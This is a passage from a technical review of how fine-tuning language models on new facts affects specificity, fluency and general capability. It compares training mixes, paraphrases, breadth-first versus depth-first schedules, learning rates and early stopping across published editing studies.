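
One of the two example unrelated facts is "Haines Borough is within Nevada", but the borough is in Alaska. This may be a slip in the example, but COUNTERFACT pairs false statements with true ones, so some of the false ones may have got into the unrelated data. If so, the added examples not only reinforced facts GPT-J had already learned but also trained it to give other answers for other subjects, which might be enough to stop a new answer from spreading.

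### The effect of the unrelated facts alone

Gangadhar and Stratos added the parts of their method one at a time. Each cell gives efficacy, generalisation and specificity, in that order.

| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | COUNTERFACT | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2 / 17.7 / 83.5 | 26.4 / 25.8 / 27.0 |
| Loss on the whole sentence | 79.6 / 58.5 / 36.8 | 99.9 / 98.9 / 21.4 |
| Loss on the answer only | 97.1 / 62.1 / 34.7 | 97.6 / 91.7 / 32.9 |
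| With 15 variants per edit | 100.0 / 92.5 / 38.0 | 99.9 / 98.7 / 29.9 |
| With 20 unrelated facts per edit as well | 98.8 / 93.6 / 72.0 | 99.9 / 97.0 / 35.6 |

On COUNTERFACT, adding unrelated facts raised specificity from 38.0 to 72.0, recovering three quarters of the specificity lost to editing, and lowered efficacy only from 100.0 to 98.8. It also more than doubled the number of training examples, but the extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since more training would normally lower specificity further.

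The ZsRE result is weaker evidence. Adding unrelated facts raised specificity from 29.9 to 35.6, but 29.9 was already above the unedited model's 27.0, so there was no net loss to reverse. Training on the question format probably explains some of the rise. On a third dataset, of 1,266 recently changed facts, plain fine-tuning lowered specificity only from 45.3 to 44.5, and the full method brought it to 45.8. The evidence for adding unrelated facts therefore comes mostly from COUNTERFACT, where the added facts have the same format as the test prompts.

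Restricting which layers are trained and adding unrelated facts each helped, even when the other was already in place. When Gangadhar and Stratos trained only layers 3 to 5 of GPT-J, adding unrelated facts raised specificity from 54.2 to 80.2 and the harmonic mean to 91.1.

They also added unrelated facts to the training data for SWEA⊕OS, a specialised editor that makes changes only when it detects the subject of an edit. Its specificity rose only from 79.0 to 79.4. This fits the idea that unrelated facts mainly teach a model where an edit doesn't apply, since this editor already has that restriction built in. Experiments on updates to programming interfaces had a contrary result, so the COUNTERFACT gain may not extend to other kinds of edit.

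### A cost in the generated text

None of these scores measures how well the edited model writes. Gangadhar and Stratos's edited GPT-J had a fluency score of 352 when generating text, compared with 622 for the unedited model. That is not far above the score of 294 that Meng and colleagues called complete generation failure.

Fluency was 626 after plain fine-tuning. Computing the loss on the answer alone lowered it to 564, adding the variants lowered it to 551, and adding the unrelated facts, which improved specificity the most, lowered it to 352. Fluency probably fell so far because all 360,000 examples train the model to produce a word or two after a prompt, and none trains it to keep writing.

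The repair was to add ordinary text. Gangadhar and Stratos minimised

(1 − γ) × loss on the facts + γ × loss on random Wikipedia text, with γ = 0.1

Fluency recovered to 609. Consistency, which measures how closely the generated text resembles a reference text on the subject, recovered from 5.2 to 29.2, just below the unedited model's 29.4. The harmonic mean fell from 86.5 to 84.8. Wikipedia is used here for the same purpose as pretraining text in other researchers' work.

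Fine-tuning newer models similarly harms their ability to write answers more than their ability to choose them. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three small assistant models on 9,600 questions and answers about new facts. Scores on MMLU, which they measured by the likelihood of the answer options, changed by 0.4 points on average. Scores on four tests that require a written answer fell by 35 points. On a test of instruction-following, the median response shrank from 190 words to 20.

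Shi and colleagues then added to every batch an equal number of the original model's replies to general instructions, and penalized the model being trained for departing from the original's predictions on those replies. The average decline over all five tests fell from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts about as well as before. When they applied the penalty to the answers about the new facts instead, the decline was still 20.6 points. The protection evidently depends on the kind of text used for it, so short factual statements are a poor way to preserve a model's ability to write long replies.

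### Random facts or similar ones

For single edits, Gangadhar and Stratos used the 15 facts most similar to each edit instead of random ones. They measured similarity with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors so that their meanings can be compared. They suggest that fine-tuning on so few examples is more sensitive to which ones are used. Coverage probably matters too, because 200,000 random draws will include facts close to almost any edit, while 15 random draws may include none.

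With similar facts added to the training data, GPT-2 XL had a specificity of 69.0, compared with 40.4 for plain fine-tuning and 75.4 for ROME. Gangadhar and Stratos give no single-edit scores for random facts, so their results don't show how large the advantage of similar facts over random ones is.

In *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that contribute most to a given fact. They added noise to the prompt so that the model no longer produced the answer, then restored one neuron at a time to its normal value and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. About 1 per cent of neurons had a large effect. Facts with the same relation, such as "the mother tongue of", relied on many of the same neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, the most common neuron for a relation was among the top neurons for about 95 per cent of the facts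 tested.

If so, an edit to one person's mother tongue is particularly at risk of changing the model's answers about other people's mother tongues. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained only the top 1 per cent of neurons, and for each edit added prompts with the same relation and randomly chosen subjects. They trained the model to match the unedited model's probabilities on these prompts, whether or not its answers were right. This target matches the strict reading of specificity.

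They tested GPT-2 XL on 2,000 COUNTERFACT edits for which it had known the original fact.

| Training | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top neurons, same-relation data | 98.5 | 87.2 | 79.4 |
| Top neurons, random data | 98.5 | 88.6 | 56.9 |
| Random neurons | 94.5 | 66.0 | 32.1 |

Choosing data by relation raised specificity by more than 22 points and barely lowered the other scores. The choice of neurons also seems to matter, since training the wrong ones lost more than twice as many points (last row). The test favours same-relation data, because COUNTERFACT's neighbourhood prompts share the edit's relation. Protection for facts with other relations might be weaker.

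*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) added questions about another kind of neighbouring fact, with answers generated by the unedited model. For an edit about the United Kingdom, the questions concern other British facts, such as which river flows through London. Editing without these questions had lowered specificity from 97.0 to 85.5. Adding sixty of them per edit, which doubled the training data, raised it to 90.1, recovering about two fifths of the loss without lowering scores on the other measures.

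Similarity between subjects also seems to determine which facts suffer. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B which countries invented places were in. Some places had plausible names, such as Bergadena, and others had random identifiers. With 10,000 plausible names, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points, compared with 2.1 for identifiers. With a million plausible names, it fell by 39 points, while with identifiers it never fell by more than four. The model learned the invented facts fully in both cases, so neither the number of new facts nor learning them explains the difference. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test whether adding facts about real places with similar names to the training data would prevent the loss, but those facts most need protection.

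### Facts left out of the mix

No training set can include everything a model knows, so the practical value of adding unrelated facts depends on whether they also protect facts outside the training set. In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. At the end, the model got 99 per cent of the known facts in the training set right, but its accuracy on held-out known facts of the same kinds had fallen from a peak of 93 per cent to 78 per cent. When they trained it on known facts alone, its held-out accuracy ended at 96 per cent, so learning the new facts caused the loss.

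This shows that a half-and-half mix is not enough. The mix may still have helped, but Kaplan and colleagues report no run on new facts alone to compare it with. They greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on held-out facts, without changing the examples, by penalising changes in the model's predictions relative to a snapshot taken after one epoch on the known facts. Accuracy on the held-out facts then ended at 91 per cent, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. Penalising the distance the weights moved from a snapshot left accuracy at 81 per cent.

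*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* reports a similar gap between rehearsed and unrehearsed facts.

Before fine-tuning, the model in that 2026 paper could match 43 terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, to their identifiers. In this small sample, the model was 90 per cent less likely to get worse at matching terms in the fine-tuning data than terms left out of it.

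In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) varied the share of old facts in the training mix and the number of old people those facts covered. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then on biographies of 20,000 new people mixed with some of the old ones. One version had one biography for every old person, and another had two for half of them. The table gives the percentage of old facts for which the model got the first token right.

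| Share of old biographies | Everyone covered | Half covered |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 95.1 | 82.6 |
| 20% | 94.9 | 82.8 |
| 10% | 94.2 | 82.8 |

Without old biographies, the figure was 25.2. Changing the share within this range hardly affected the figure, while halving the coverage lowered it by about 12 points. Accuracy on the new people was above 95 per cent throughout.

The half-covered runs also suggest that covering some people partly protects what the model knows about the others. If the model remembered the covered people as well as it did in the other runs, at about 95 per cent, it must have got about 70 per cent right for those left out, far more than 25 per cent. The protection may spread unusually widely here because every biography has the same five attributes and the model has learned little else. When Wang and colleagues used real ZsRE facts, with old material generated by the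 model itself, accuracy on earlier knowledge rose only from 34.6 to 37.5 per cent.

*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) concludes from tests of a specialised editor that adding examples to preserve does not by itself reliably protect facts very close to an edit.

### Known facts in a LoRA adapter

Pletenev and colleagues varied the number of new facts from 1 to 3,000 and added zero, one or ten known facts for each. In separate runs, they added one or ten paraphrases instead. They sorted 21,036 questions into three categories by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each question with ten different prompts. A fact is highly known if the model always answers correctly, maybe known if it sometimes does, and unknown if it never does. A shift is positive if a fact moves to a better category after training and negative if it moves to a worse one.

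Each cell below gives the percentage of negative shifts, then accuracy on MMLU, which was 67.7 per cent before training.

| New facts | Nothing added | One known fact each | Ten known facts each | Ten paraphrases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 / 68.2 | 5.4 / 68.1 | 11.8 / 67.2 | 6.7 / 67.4 |
| 10 | 24.5 / 61.5 | 18.1 / 62.7 | 15.8 / 65.3 | 18.7 / 62.4 |
| 50 | 14.8 / 66.0 | 13.8 / 67.5 | 16.0 / 65.8 | 17.4 / 66.8 |
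| 100 | 17.2 / 66.3 | 15.1 / 66.9 | 18.1 / 65.9 | 20.4 / 65.9 |
| 500 | 19.5 / 64.9 | 19.1 / 65.5 | 21.3 / 55.4 | 25.0 / 56.6 |
| 3,000 | 23.5 / 57.9 | 20.2 / 62.3 | 14.9 / 55.4 | 25.3 / 44.1 |

Adding one known fact per new fact reduced negative shifts in five of the table's six rows, usually by a few points at most. Adding ten known facts per new fact reduced negative shifts in the rows with 10 and 3,000 new facts but increased them in the other four. The table therefore only partly supports Pletenev and colleagues' claim that adding known facts is the winning strategy.

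The large improvement with 3,000 new facts, from 23.5 to 14.9 per cent, has at least two explanations besides protection. The model learned only 48 per cent of the new facts in that run, against 98 per cent with nothing added, so there was less new learning to do damage. Pletenev and colleagues also drew the run's 30,000 known examples from a pool of only 2,732 highly known test questions and from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Training may therefore have included most of the highly known questions on which they later counted losses. Kaplan and colleagues' results show that good accuracy on rehearsed facts is weak evidence of accuracy on other facts.

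The positive shifts also need careful interpretation, because the test questions include the new facts used in training. Learning 98 per cent of 3,000 facts would by itself improve the category of 14 per cent of all the questions, which is most of the reported positive shift of 22.2 per cent. With ten known facts per new fact, the positive shift falls to 16.3 per cent, but lower recall of the new facts would explain the whole drop.

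The evidence that adding known facts helps is weaker on TruthfulQA than on MMLU. Accuracy at picking the one true answer fell from 38.2 per cent before training to 29.4 after training on 3,000 new facts. It fell further, to 25.7, when one known fact was added per new fact, and to 26.3 with ten, but only to 31.9 with one paraphrase per new fact. Both tests are multiple-choice and may understate the damage to written answers. BLEU, which measures the overlap between the model's written TruthfulQA answers and reference answers, fell from 35.8 to 11.4 after training on 3,000 new facts, and to 5.6 when each came with one known fact.

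Adding known facts also failed to preserve the model's tendency to decline questions it could not answer. The original model declined 3,189 questions, or 15 per cent. After training on a single new fact it declined 758, and with ten known facts added it declined none. Every example in the mix has an answer, so the known facts only trained the model further to answer.

*PALoRA* (2026) nevertheless uses three known facts for each new one. It cites Pletenev and colleagues for the mixture, though they tested only ratios below and above three.

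### Rewording the new facts

Paraphrases mainly improve generalisation. In Gangadhar and Stratos' COUNTERFACT runs, the 15 variants raised it from 62.1 to 92.5, and *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) also reports a marked gain from five variants with random text in front. They can also affect specificity. In a small test without added facts, Zhou and colleagues found that random prefixes raised specificity from 27.0 to 42.1.

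O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, for example that a certain metal melts when cooled. One condition repeated the same statement in two formats, while the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and practical consequences. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the earlier nineteen in the first condition and 46 per cent in the second.

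A further experiment varied the wording of the training examples separately for the earlier fact and for the ten facts that came after it. Varying the wording for the later facts raised accuracy on the earlier one by 37.6 points, while varying it for the earlier fact made no clear difference. Rewording a new fact therefore protected other facts, even without unrelated examples in the training data.

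Pletenev and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, since ten paraphrases per fact increased negative shifts in five of six rows and lowered MMLU to 44.1 per cent in the last. The number of steps may explain the difference. O'Neill and colleagues compared 24 steps on varied examples with 24 steps on a repeated statement, whereas Pletenev and colleagues added paraphrases and trained on eleven times as many examples. O'Neill and colleagues also note that repeating one statement changes the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples. Some of the protection may therefore come from smaller weight changes, which would make the distance explanation plausible again.

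### Ten epochs at one learning rate

Pletenev and colleagues trained for ten epochs at the same learning rate on every mix in their published tables. Adding ten known facts for each of 3,000 new ones therefore lengthens the run from about 1,900 steps to more than 20,000, which means the comparison changes both the mix and the number of steps.

The paraphrase runs partly test whether the extra training steps cause the damage, because ten paraphrases add as many examples as ten known facts. With 500 new facts, MMLU fell from 64.9 to 55.4 per cent with known facts and to 56.6 with paraphrases. The similarity of these losses suggests that the extra steps caused most of the damage. With 3,000 new facts, the known-fact run scored much higher than the paraphrase run, at 55.4 against 44.1, and it had fewer negative shifts in every row except the first. Known facts therefore do seem to protect the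 model compared with paraphrases in runs of equal length, although part of the difference at 3,000 could again come from learning fewer new facts.

Runs trained for the same number of epochs can also be at different stages of learning and forgetting. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on two sets of invented biographies and then on new people whose answers overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, even without old examples in the training data, and then slowly declined. When the new answers overlapped with both sets, recall declined slowly without the early collapse. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a similar early collapse, which replaying old biographies reduced but did not prevent.

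This could explain the odd row in Pletenev and colleagues' table, where training on 10 new facts did more damage than training on 50 or 100. Ten facts fill less than one batch, so that run lasted only ten steps and had few different answers to learn from. It may have stopped during the collapse. If so, adding ten known facts for each new one would have helped by extending the run to 70 steps and by making the answers more varied.

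Edits also differ in how much training they need. Zhou and colleagues trained on different relations until the loss was low enough and found that the number of epochs varied widely, even between wordings of the same relation. Any fixed number of epochs will therefore overtrain some edits and undertrain others. To isolate the effect of the training mix, an experiment would have to train on each mix until the model had learned the new facts equally well, using a learning rate chosen for that mix, and then test old facts that were in none of the mixes. Pletenev and colleagues list early stopping among the questions they left open.

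## Choosing the learning rate, the number of steps and the order of training

Fine-tuning may also have looked weak at editing because researchers ran it badly. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues blame the order in which earlier researchers trained on the edits, their use of one example per step, and their choice of weights to train.

### One edit at a time, or all of them repeatedly

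Yang and colleagues examined the code for earlier editing methods and found that it trains on each edit until the model has memorised it, then moves on to the next and never returns. They call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, which means it passes over the whole set of edits repeatedly, in a new random order each time. With 1,000 edits and 25 steps per edit, both schedules take 25,000 steps, but depth-first training finishes with the first edit at step 25 and trains on other facts for the remaining 24,975 steps.

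The older practice hasn't died out. *MuEdit* (2026) trains its fine-tuning baseline for 30 epochs on each edit, at a learning rate of 0.0003.

To isolate the effect of order, Yang and colleagues ran both schedules on 1,000 edits, with one example per step and all other settings unchanged. The table shows their results for FT-M, a baseline that trains part of one layer and computes the loss on the whole answer. Each cell gives efficacy, generalisation and general capability, in that order. General capability is the average score on five tests, covering general knowledge, search-engine questions, the tone of film reviews, translation and school mathematics.

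| FT-M, 1,000 edits | Depth-first | Breadth-first | Unedited capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | 75.3 / 67.2 / 28.3 | 99.7 / 91.8 / 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, COUNTERFACT | 80.0 / 52.6 / 29.9 | 99.9 / 75.1 / 30.9 | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B, ZsRE | 41.1 / 24.6 / 18.1 | 100.0 / 83.5 / 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Mistral-7B, COUNTERFACT | 59.7 / 25.6 / 16.9 | 99.9 / 59.1 / 20.5 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 58.7 / 34.6 / 25.4 | 99.8 / 77.6 / 34.3 | 58.5 |
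| Qwen2.5-7B, COUNTERFACT | 67.7 / 25.6 / 32.6 | 99.9 / 35.4 / 33.2 | 58.5 |

Breadth-first training raised efficacy to at least 99.7 per cent in every row, but it did much less for general capability. On ZsRE, Llama-3-8B had lost 29 points under depth-first training, and breadth-first training recovered 11 of them. On COUNTERFACT, it recovered only one point. Mistral's capability on ZsRE fell further, from 18.1 to 15.6, which is about a third of the unedited model's score. The order of training therefore explains why the edits didn't last, but not most of the loss in general capability.

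Yang and colleagues also tracked the ZsRE run on Llama-3-8B during training, with the edits split into five groups of 200. At the end of depth-first training, the model gave the new answer for 96 per cent of the last group but only 51 per cent of the first. After five breadth-first passes, it gave the new answer for at least 97 per cent of each group.

This is ordinary forgetting, applied to earlier edits. While the model trains on the 900th edit, the first 899 are unrelated facts missing from the batch. Breadth-first training puts them back, much as Gangadhar and Stratos add unrelated facts to their training data. It mainly protects the facts it includes, which fits the table, where the edits recover but general capability mostly doesn't. Yang and colleagues present the result as a lesson about implementation, but it is just as much evidence that the training mix matters.

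Breadth-first training needs all the edits at the start, but in practice corrections arrive over time. Yang and colleagues suggest retraining on all accumulated edits whenever a new one arrives, or collecting edits into small batches first. They reasonably consider the added computation negligible next to pretraining. Still, comparing this method with editors built to handle a stream of edits without revisiting earlier ones gives fine-tuning an advantage unrelated to how well it edits.

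The efficacy of FT-L, the bounded baseline, stayed below 1 per cent under both schedules. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a loss that covers only the last token of the answer. A low score for FT-L in a recent paper may therefore be little evidence about the effect of bounding the weights.

### Batch size and the choice of weights

Yang and colleagues next kept breadth-first training and raised the number of examples per step. FT-M's general capability improved substantially and exceeded that of AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that gives more important matrices a higher rank. AdaLoRA's general capability improved only modestly. Generalisation fell somewhat for both methods, and more for AdaLoRA.

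Their explanation is that averaging the gradient over many examples makes it less erratic than the gradient from a single example. That is plausible, but larger batches also mean fewer steps. If the number of epochs stayed the same, a batch size of 100 meant ten steps per epoch instead of 1,000, and the weights probably changed much less. Smaller changes to the weights would also preserve capability and weaken generalisation.

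The choice of which weights to train affects general capability but has very little effect on efficacy. Each layer of these models has an attention block, which passes information between words, and a feed-forward block, which processes each word separately. The feed-forward block expands a vector with an up-projection matrix and shrinks it with a down-projection matrix. Yang and colleagues trained each of five components in every layer separately, with 1,000 ZsRE edits per run and 160 runs for Llama-3-8B alone. Training almost any component in any layer gave near-perfect efficacy. Edits generalised better when they trained larger components or early layers, roughly the third to the eighth. General capability held up best when they trained only an up- or down-projection matrix, usually in a later layer.

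They gave priority to capability, reasoning that reworded training examples can repair generalisation afterwards. For Llama-3-8B they chose the down-projection matrix in layer 22, which holds about 59 million of its eight billion weights. For Qwen2.5-7B they chose the down-projection matrix in layer 6, and for Mistral-7B the whole of layer 23. They made these choices using ZsRE edits and three of the five capability tests later used to judge the method, so the ZsRE results may slightly overstate its performance.

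### LocFT-BF at 3,000 and 100,000 edits

Yang and colleagues combine breadth-first training, batches and a chosen location in a method they call LocFT-BF. They tested it with 3,000 edits, then repeated the test in LlamaFactory, a widely used fine-tuning library, where they also trained all the weights for comparison. Each table cell again gives efficacy, generalisation and general capability.

| 3,000 edits | LocFT-BF | LocFT-BF in LlamaFactory | All weights in LlamaFactory |
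|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | 99.0 / 75.8 / 57.0 | 95.1 / 79.1 / 56.0 | 98.5 / 87.6 / 40.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, COUNTERFACT | 99.7 / 33.2 / 57.1 | 99.1 / 71.5 / 56.6 | 99.6 / 95.1 / 31.5 |
| Mistral-7B, ZsRE | 98.9 / 49.6 / 42.7 | 95.0 / 71.4 / 41.4 | 96.4 / 87.4 / 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B, COUNTERFACT | 99.7 / 39.5 / 41.5 | 98.8 / 58.6 / 41.7 | 99.5 / 95.7 / 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 98.9 / 74.4 / 59.1 | 98.8 / 75.7 / 60.8 | 99.2 / 84.7 / 59.1 |
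| Qwen2.5-7B, COUNTERFACT | 99.7 / 11.8 / 58.5 | 99.4 / 41.8 / 59.3 | 99.7 / 76.2 / 53.5 |

Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly all of their general capability, and Mistral lost two or three points. The specialised editors had much lower efficacy in most cases. On ZsRE with Llama-3-8B, the best of them reached 66.7 per cent.

The third column gives a good reason to train few weights. On Llama and Mistral, training all the weights generalised much better but lowered capability by between 17 and 29 points on these two datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning is too destructive to be practical, but Qwen kept its capability after 3,000 ZsRE edits and lost only five points on COUNTERFACT.

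The second column uses the same method and edits as the first, yet generalisation on COUNTERFACT more than doubles for Llama-3-8B, from 33 to 72. Yang and colleagues attribute the change to small differences in implementation, such as whether the loss averages over tokens or over examples. If such details can change a score by nearly 40 points, rankings of editors that differ by a few points don't mean much.

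After 100,000 ZsRE edits, LocFT-BF kept near-perfect efficacy on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and preserved their general capability, although generalisation declined. With two competing editing methods, general capability fell sharply beyond 20,000 edits. On Qwen2.5-72B, LocFT-BF reached 99.8 per cent efficacy and 57.6 per cent generalisation after 100,000 edits, and general capability fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

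The paper does not give the learning rate or the number of epochs for LocFT-BF, and it describes no experiment that varied either. This is a considerable gap in its argument that fine-tuning failed because of poor settings.

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, reran LocFT-BF at a learning rate of 0.0005 for 25 epochs in batches of 100, which comes to 750 steps for 3,000 edits. They also measured specificity, whereas Yang and colleagues had measured general capability instead, as the more rigorous test. Their strict specificity measure counts every changed prediction, so an unedited model scores 100. LocFT-BF scored 1.9 after 3,000 COUNTERFACT edits to Llama-3-8B. After 3,000 ZsRE edits it scored 51.2, and general capability was unharmed at 62.1.

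The two papers also differ on general capability after the COUNTERFACT edits. Yang and colleagues found almost no loss, while Jeong and colleagues found a fall from 62.1 to 41.9, although both trained the same matrix and averaged the same five tests. The unedited scores differ by five points, so the testing can't have been identical, but that difference is too small to explain a 20-point loss. A higher learning rate or a longer run in the second paper could explain it, but nobody can check this without the first paper's settings.

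### When to stop training on an edit

The usual loss keeps falling until the probability of the answer reaches 1. Jeong and colleagues point out that training therefore keeps raising this probability even after the model gives the right answer. These extra steps gain little and can still disturb other predictions, which is the reason to stop early.

*Model Merging for Knowledge Editing* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds a stopping rule into the training loop. The model trains on one edit for up to K consecutive steps, but moves on as soon as the loss on that edit falls below a threshold τ. It repeats this pass over all the edits for E epochs. Later passes train only on edits whose loss is above τ, including any that have risen back above it. Setting E = 1 gives depth-first training, and setting K = 1 gives breadth-first training with a batch size of one.

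The researchers trained the feed-forward block of Qwen2.5-7B's fifth layer on facts from ZsRE at a learning rate of 0.0005. They always allowed at most 30 steps per edit, but varied how these were divided between epochs and consecutive steps.

| Epochs × steps per visit | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 30 | 75.7 | 73.3 | 27.8 |
| 2 × 15 | 93.9 | 89.9 | 26.3 |
| 3 × 10 | 97.0 | 91.6 | 26.4 |
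| 5 × 6 | 99.4 | 93.6 | 25.8 |
| 10 × 3 | 99.8 | 93.6 | 30.5 |
| 30 × 1 | 99.8 | 93.3 | 33.8 |

This closely matches what Yang and colleagues found on another model, with efficacy rising from about 75 per cent to nearly 100. Most of the gain comes from the second pass. Specificity hardly changes until there are ten passes, and then improves by a few points.

Fu and colleagues also varied the threshold and the learning rate. They evidently ran all of these sweeps depth-first, because the default row in each sweep has exactly the same figures as one pass of up to 30 steps.

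| One pass, up to 30 steps per edit | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.0005, no early stopping | 68.9 | 65.8 | 12.7 |
| Rate 0.0005, stop at loss 0.01 | 75.7 | 73.3 | 27.8 |
| Rate 0.0005, stop at loss 0.1 | 80.1 | 76.8 | 32.2 |
| Rate 0.0005, stop at loss 0.2 | 78.9 | 75.0 | 34.8 |
| Rate 0.0001, stop at loss 0.01 | 67.7 | 61.8 | 41.6 |
| Rate 0.00005, stop at loss 0.01 | 63.1 | 54.9 | 44.1 |

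For an answer of one token, losses of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to probabilities of 99, 90 and 82 per cent. Stopping at 90 per cent instead of 99 improved all three scores. This makes sense in a single pass, because each unnecessary step on a later edit could overwrite an earlier one, and the earlier edits also count towards efficacy.

Early stopping helps less when training makes several passes over the edits. In that setting, Fu and colleagues found that removing the stopping rule lowered specificity from 34.0 to 31.5 and raised efficacy slightly. Accuracy on C-Eval, a Chinese examination, was 79.6 per cent before editing, 41.6 after editing with the rule and 40.0 after editing without it. In this comparison, early stopping prevented less than two points of a roughly 40-point loss, although Fu and colleagues call it essential for general capability.

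Lowering the learning rate had a different effect from stopping early. A rate of 0.0005 gave higher efficacy and generalisation than 0.0001 or 0.00005, but lower specificity, and Fu and colleagues conclude that the best rate depends on which of these a user values. Their results don't quite establish that the rate itself caused these differences. At 0.0005, allowing 60 or 90 steps instead of 30 changed nothing, so every edit had presumably reached the threshold within 30 steps. They report no such check at the lower rates, where 30 smaller steps may not have been enough. The model trained at 0.00005 may have better specificity only because it learnt less.

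The trends across settings in Fu and colleagues' paper are probably more reliable than any single figure. After fine-tuning, they average the new weights with the original ones and discard the smallest changes, a step they call merging. Their scores for the merged model match, to the last digit, those for three passes of ten steps in their sweep, so the sweeps may describe models after merging. Before merging, the fine-tuned model scores 79.0 per cent on C-Eval in the main comparison but 41.6 in the ablation.

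Jeong and colleagues set the edit loss for each token of the answer to zero once that token's probability reaches 85 per cent, which is between Fu and colleagues' two highest thresholds. They also add one term that penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all the other tokens at that position, and another that penalises changes in the model's predictions within the prompt. On COUNTERFACT with Llama-3-8B, this raised specificity from LocFT-BF's 1.9 to 44.8 and capability from 41.9 to 60.8. Efficacy stayed at 99.7 per cent, and generalisation fell from 55.8 to 47.4. The threshold can't account for all of the improvement, since the penalties protect other answers directly, but the result shows that 25 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0005 need not ruin a model if the loss stops pushing up a token's probability once it is high enough.

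### Plotting learning against specificity

In *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) plot the whole course of training so that settings can be compared at an equal level of learning. One axis shows how well the model has learnt the new material and the other shows specificity. Each successive point on the curve shows the same run after one more step.

They trained GPT-Neo (1.3 billion weights) on one sentence defining something absent from its training data, then tested whether it could draw inferences from the definition. For example, after training on a sentence that defines *Dracula* as a horror serial, the model should rate "scared" as more likely than "athletic" in "Dracula makes me feel ...". Each definition was the only training example, so one epoch was one step, and the curves cover zero to eight epochs.

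The shape of the curve depended on the kind of test. When the answer appeared word for word in the definition, the model improved a great deal, with only slight damage to its predictions about other things. On harder sentences from Wikipedia, where most answers weren't in the definition, longer training worsened both specificity and the predictions it was supposed to improve. On questions like the *Dracula* one, accuracy rose about as much as it did when the definition was placed in the prompt, and specificity changed less regularly.

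Onoe and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for the *Dracula*-type questions and 0.00003 for the Wikipedia sentences because these rates performed best. One curve per dataset can't show whether the rate itself matters; that would take a curve for each rate on the same plot. If a lower rate only slows training, its curve should coincide with the others, but if it protects other knowledge, its curve should show better specificity at the same level of learning.

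Their main results cover only the end of training, which can be misleading. On the *Dracula* type of question, fine-tuning all of GPT-Neo's weights raised accuracy from 34.1 to 57.7 per cent but lowered accuracy on similar entities from 34.1 to 18.3 per cent. On the Wikipedia sentences, specificity barely changed. This difference can't be attributed to the kind of question alone, because the specificity tests and training settings also differed. The first result comes from ten steps at a learning rate of 0.0005, more than 160 times the rate of 0.000003 used for five steps in the second.

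### Nine learning rates on Gemma-3-1B

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a much wider sweep, though not on single edits, with nine peak learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0003. They trained all the weights of Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, on educational web pages collected after the model's knowledge cutoff. In each run, they raised the learning rate to its peak over the first 500 steps and then lowered it to a tenth of that. They tested the model on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, generated from daily news, about events before and after the original cutoff.

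Knowledge of new events improved as the learning rate rose, peaked near 0.00003 and collapsed at the highest rates. Knowledge of earlier events followed the same pattern but was more sensitive to rates that were too high. In contrast, average accuracy on thirteen general tests was flat at lower rates and still rising at 0.0003, where factual recall had already fallen substantially.

Choosing the learning rate by general capability would therefore have given one about ten times too high for factual recall. Öncel and colleagues suggest that particular facts depend on precise weights, while reasoning is more spread out and harder to disturb. The training text may also have helped the capability scores, since educational pages are good preparation for tests of science and common sense. High capability scores do not guarantee that a model has kept its facts, as the rerun of LocFT-BF on ZsRE also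 suggests.

Öncel and colleagues also counted the questions that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. With the best settings for Gemma, 20.7 per cent of true-or-false questions about earlier events became right and 13.1 per cent became wrong. Both figures rose with the learning rate. Across five models, gains exceeded losses by the most at rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005, and for Gemma losses exceeded gains at the highest rates. Over 191 measurements from various models and settings, each additional answer gained came with about 0.6 additional answers lost, and no setting gave large gains with almost no losses. They take this to mean that learning and forgetting are one process, because the same changes to the weights cause both.

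That agrees with the valley picture, though true-or-false questions probably exaggerate the connection. When a model gives "true" and "false" similar probabilities, its answer can flip by chance from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and anything that disturbs the model will cause more flips in both directions.

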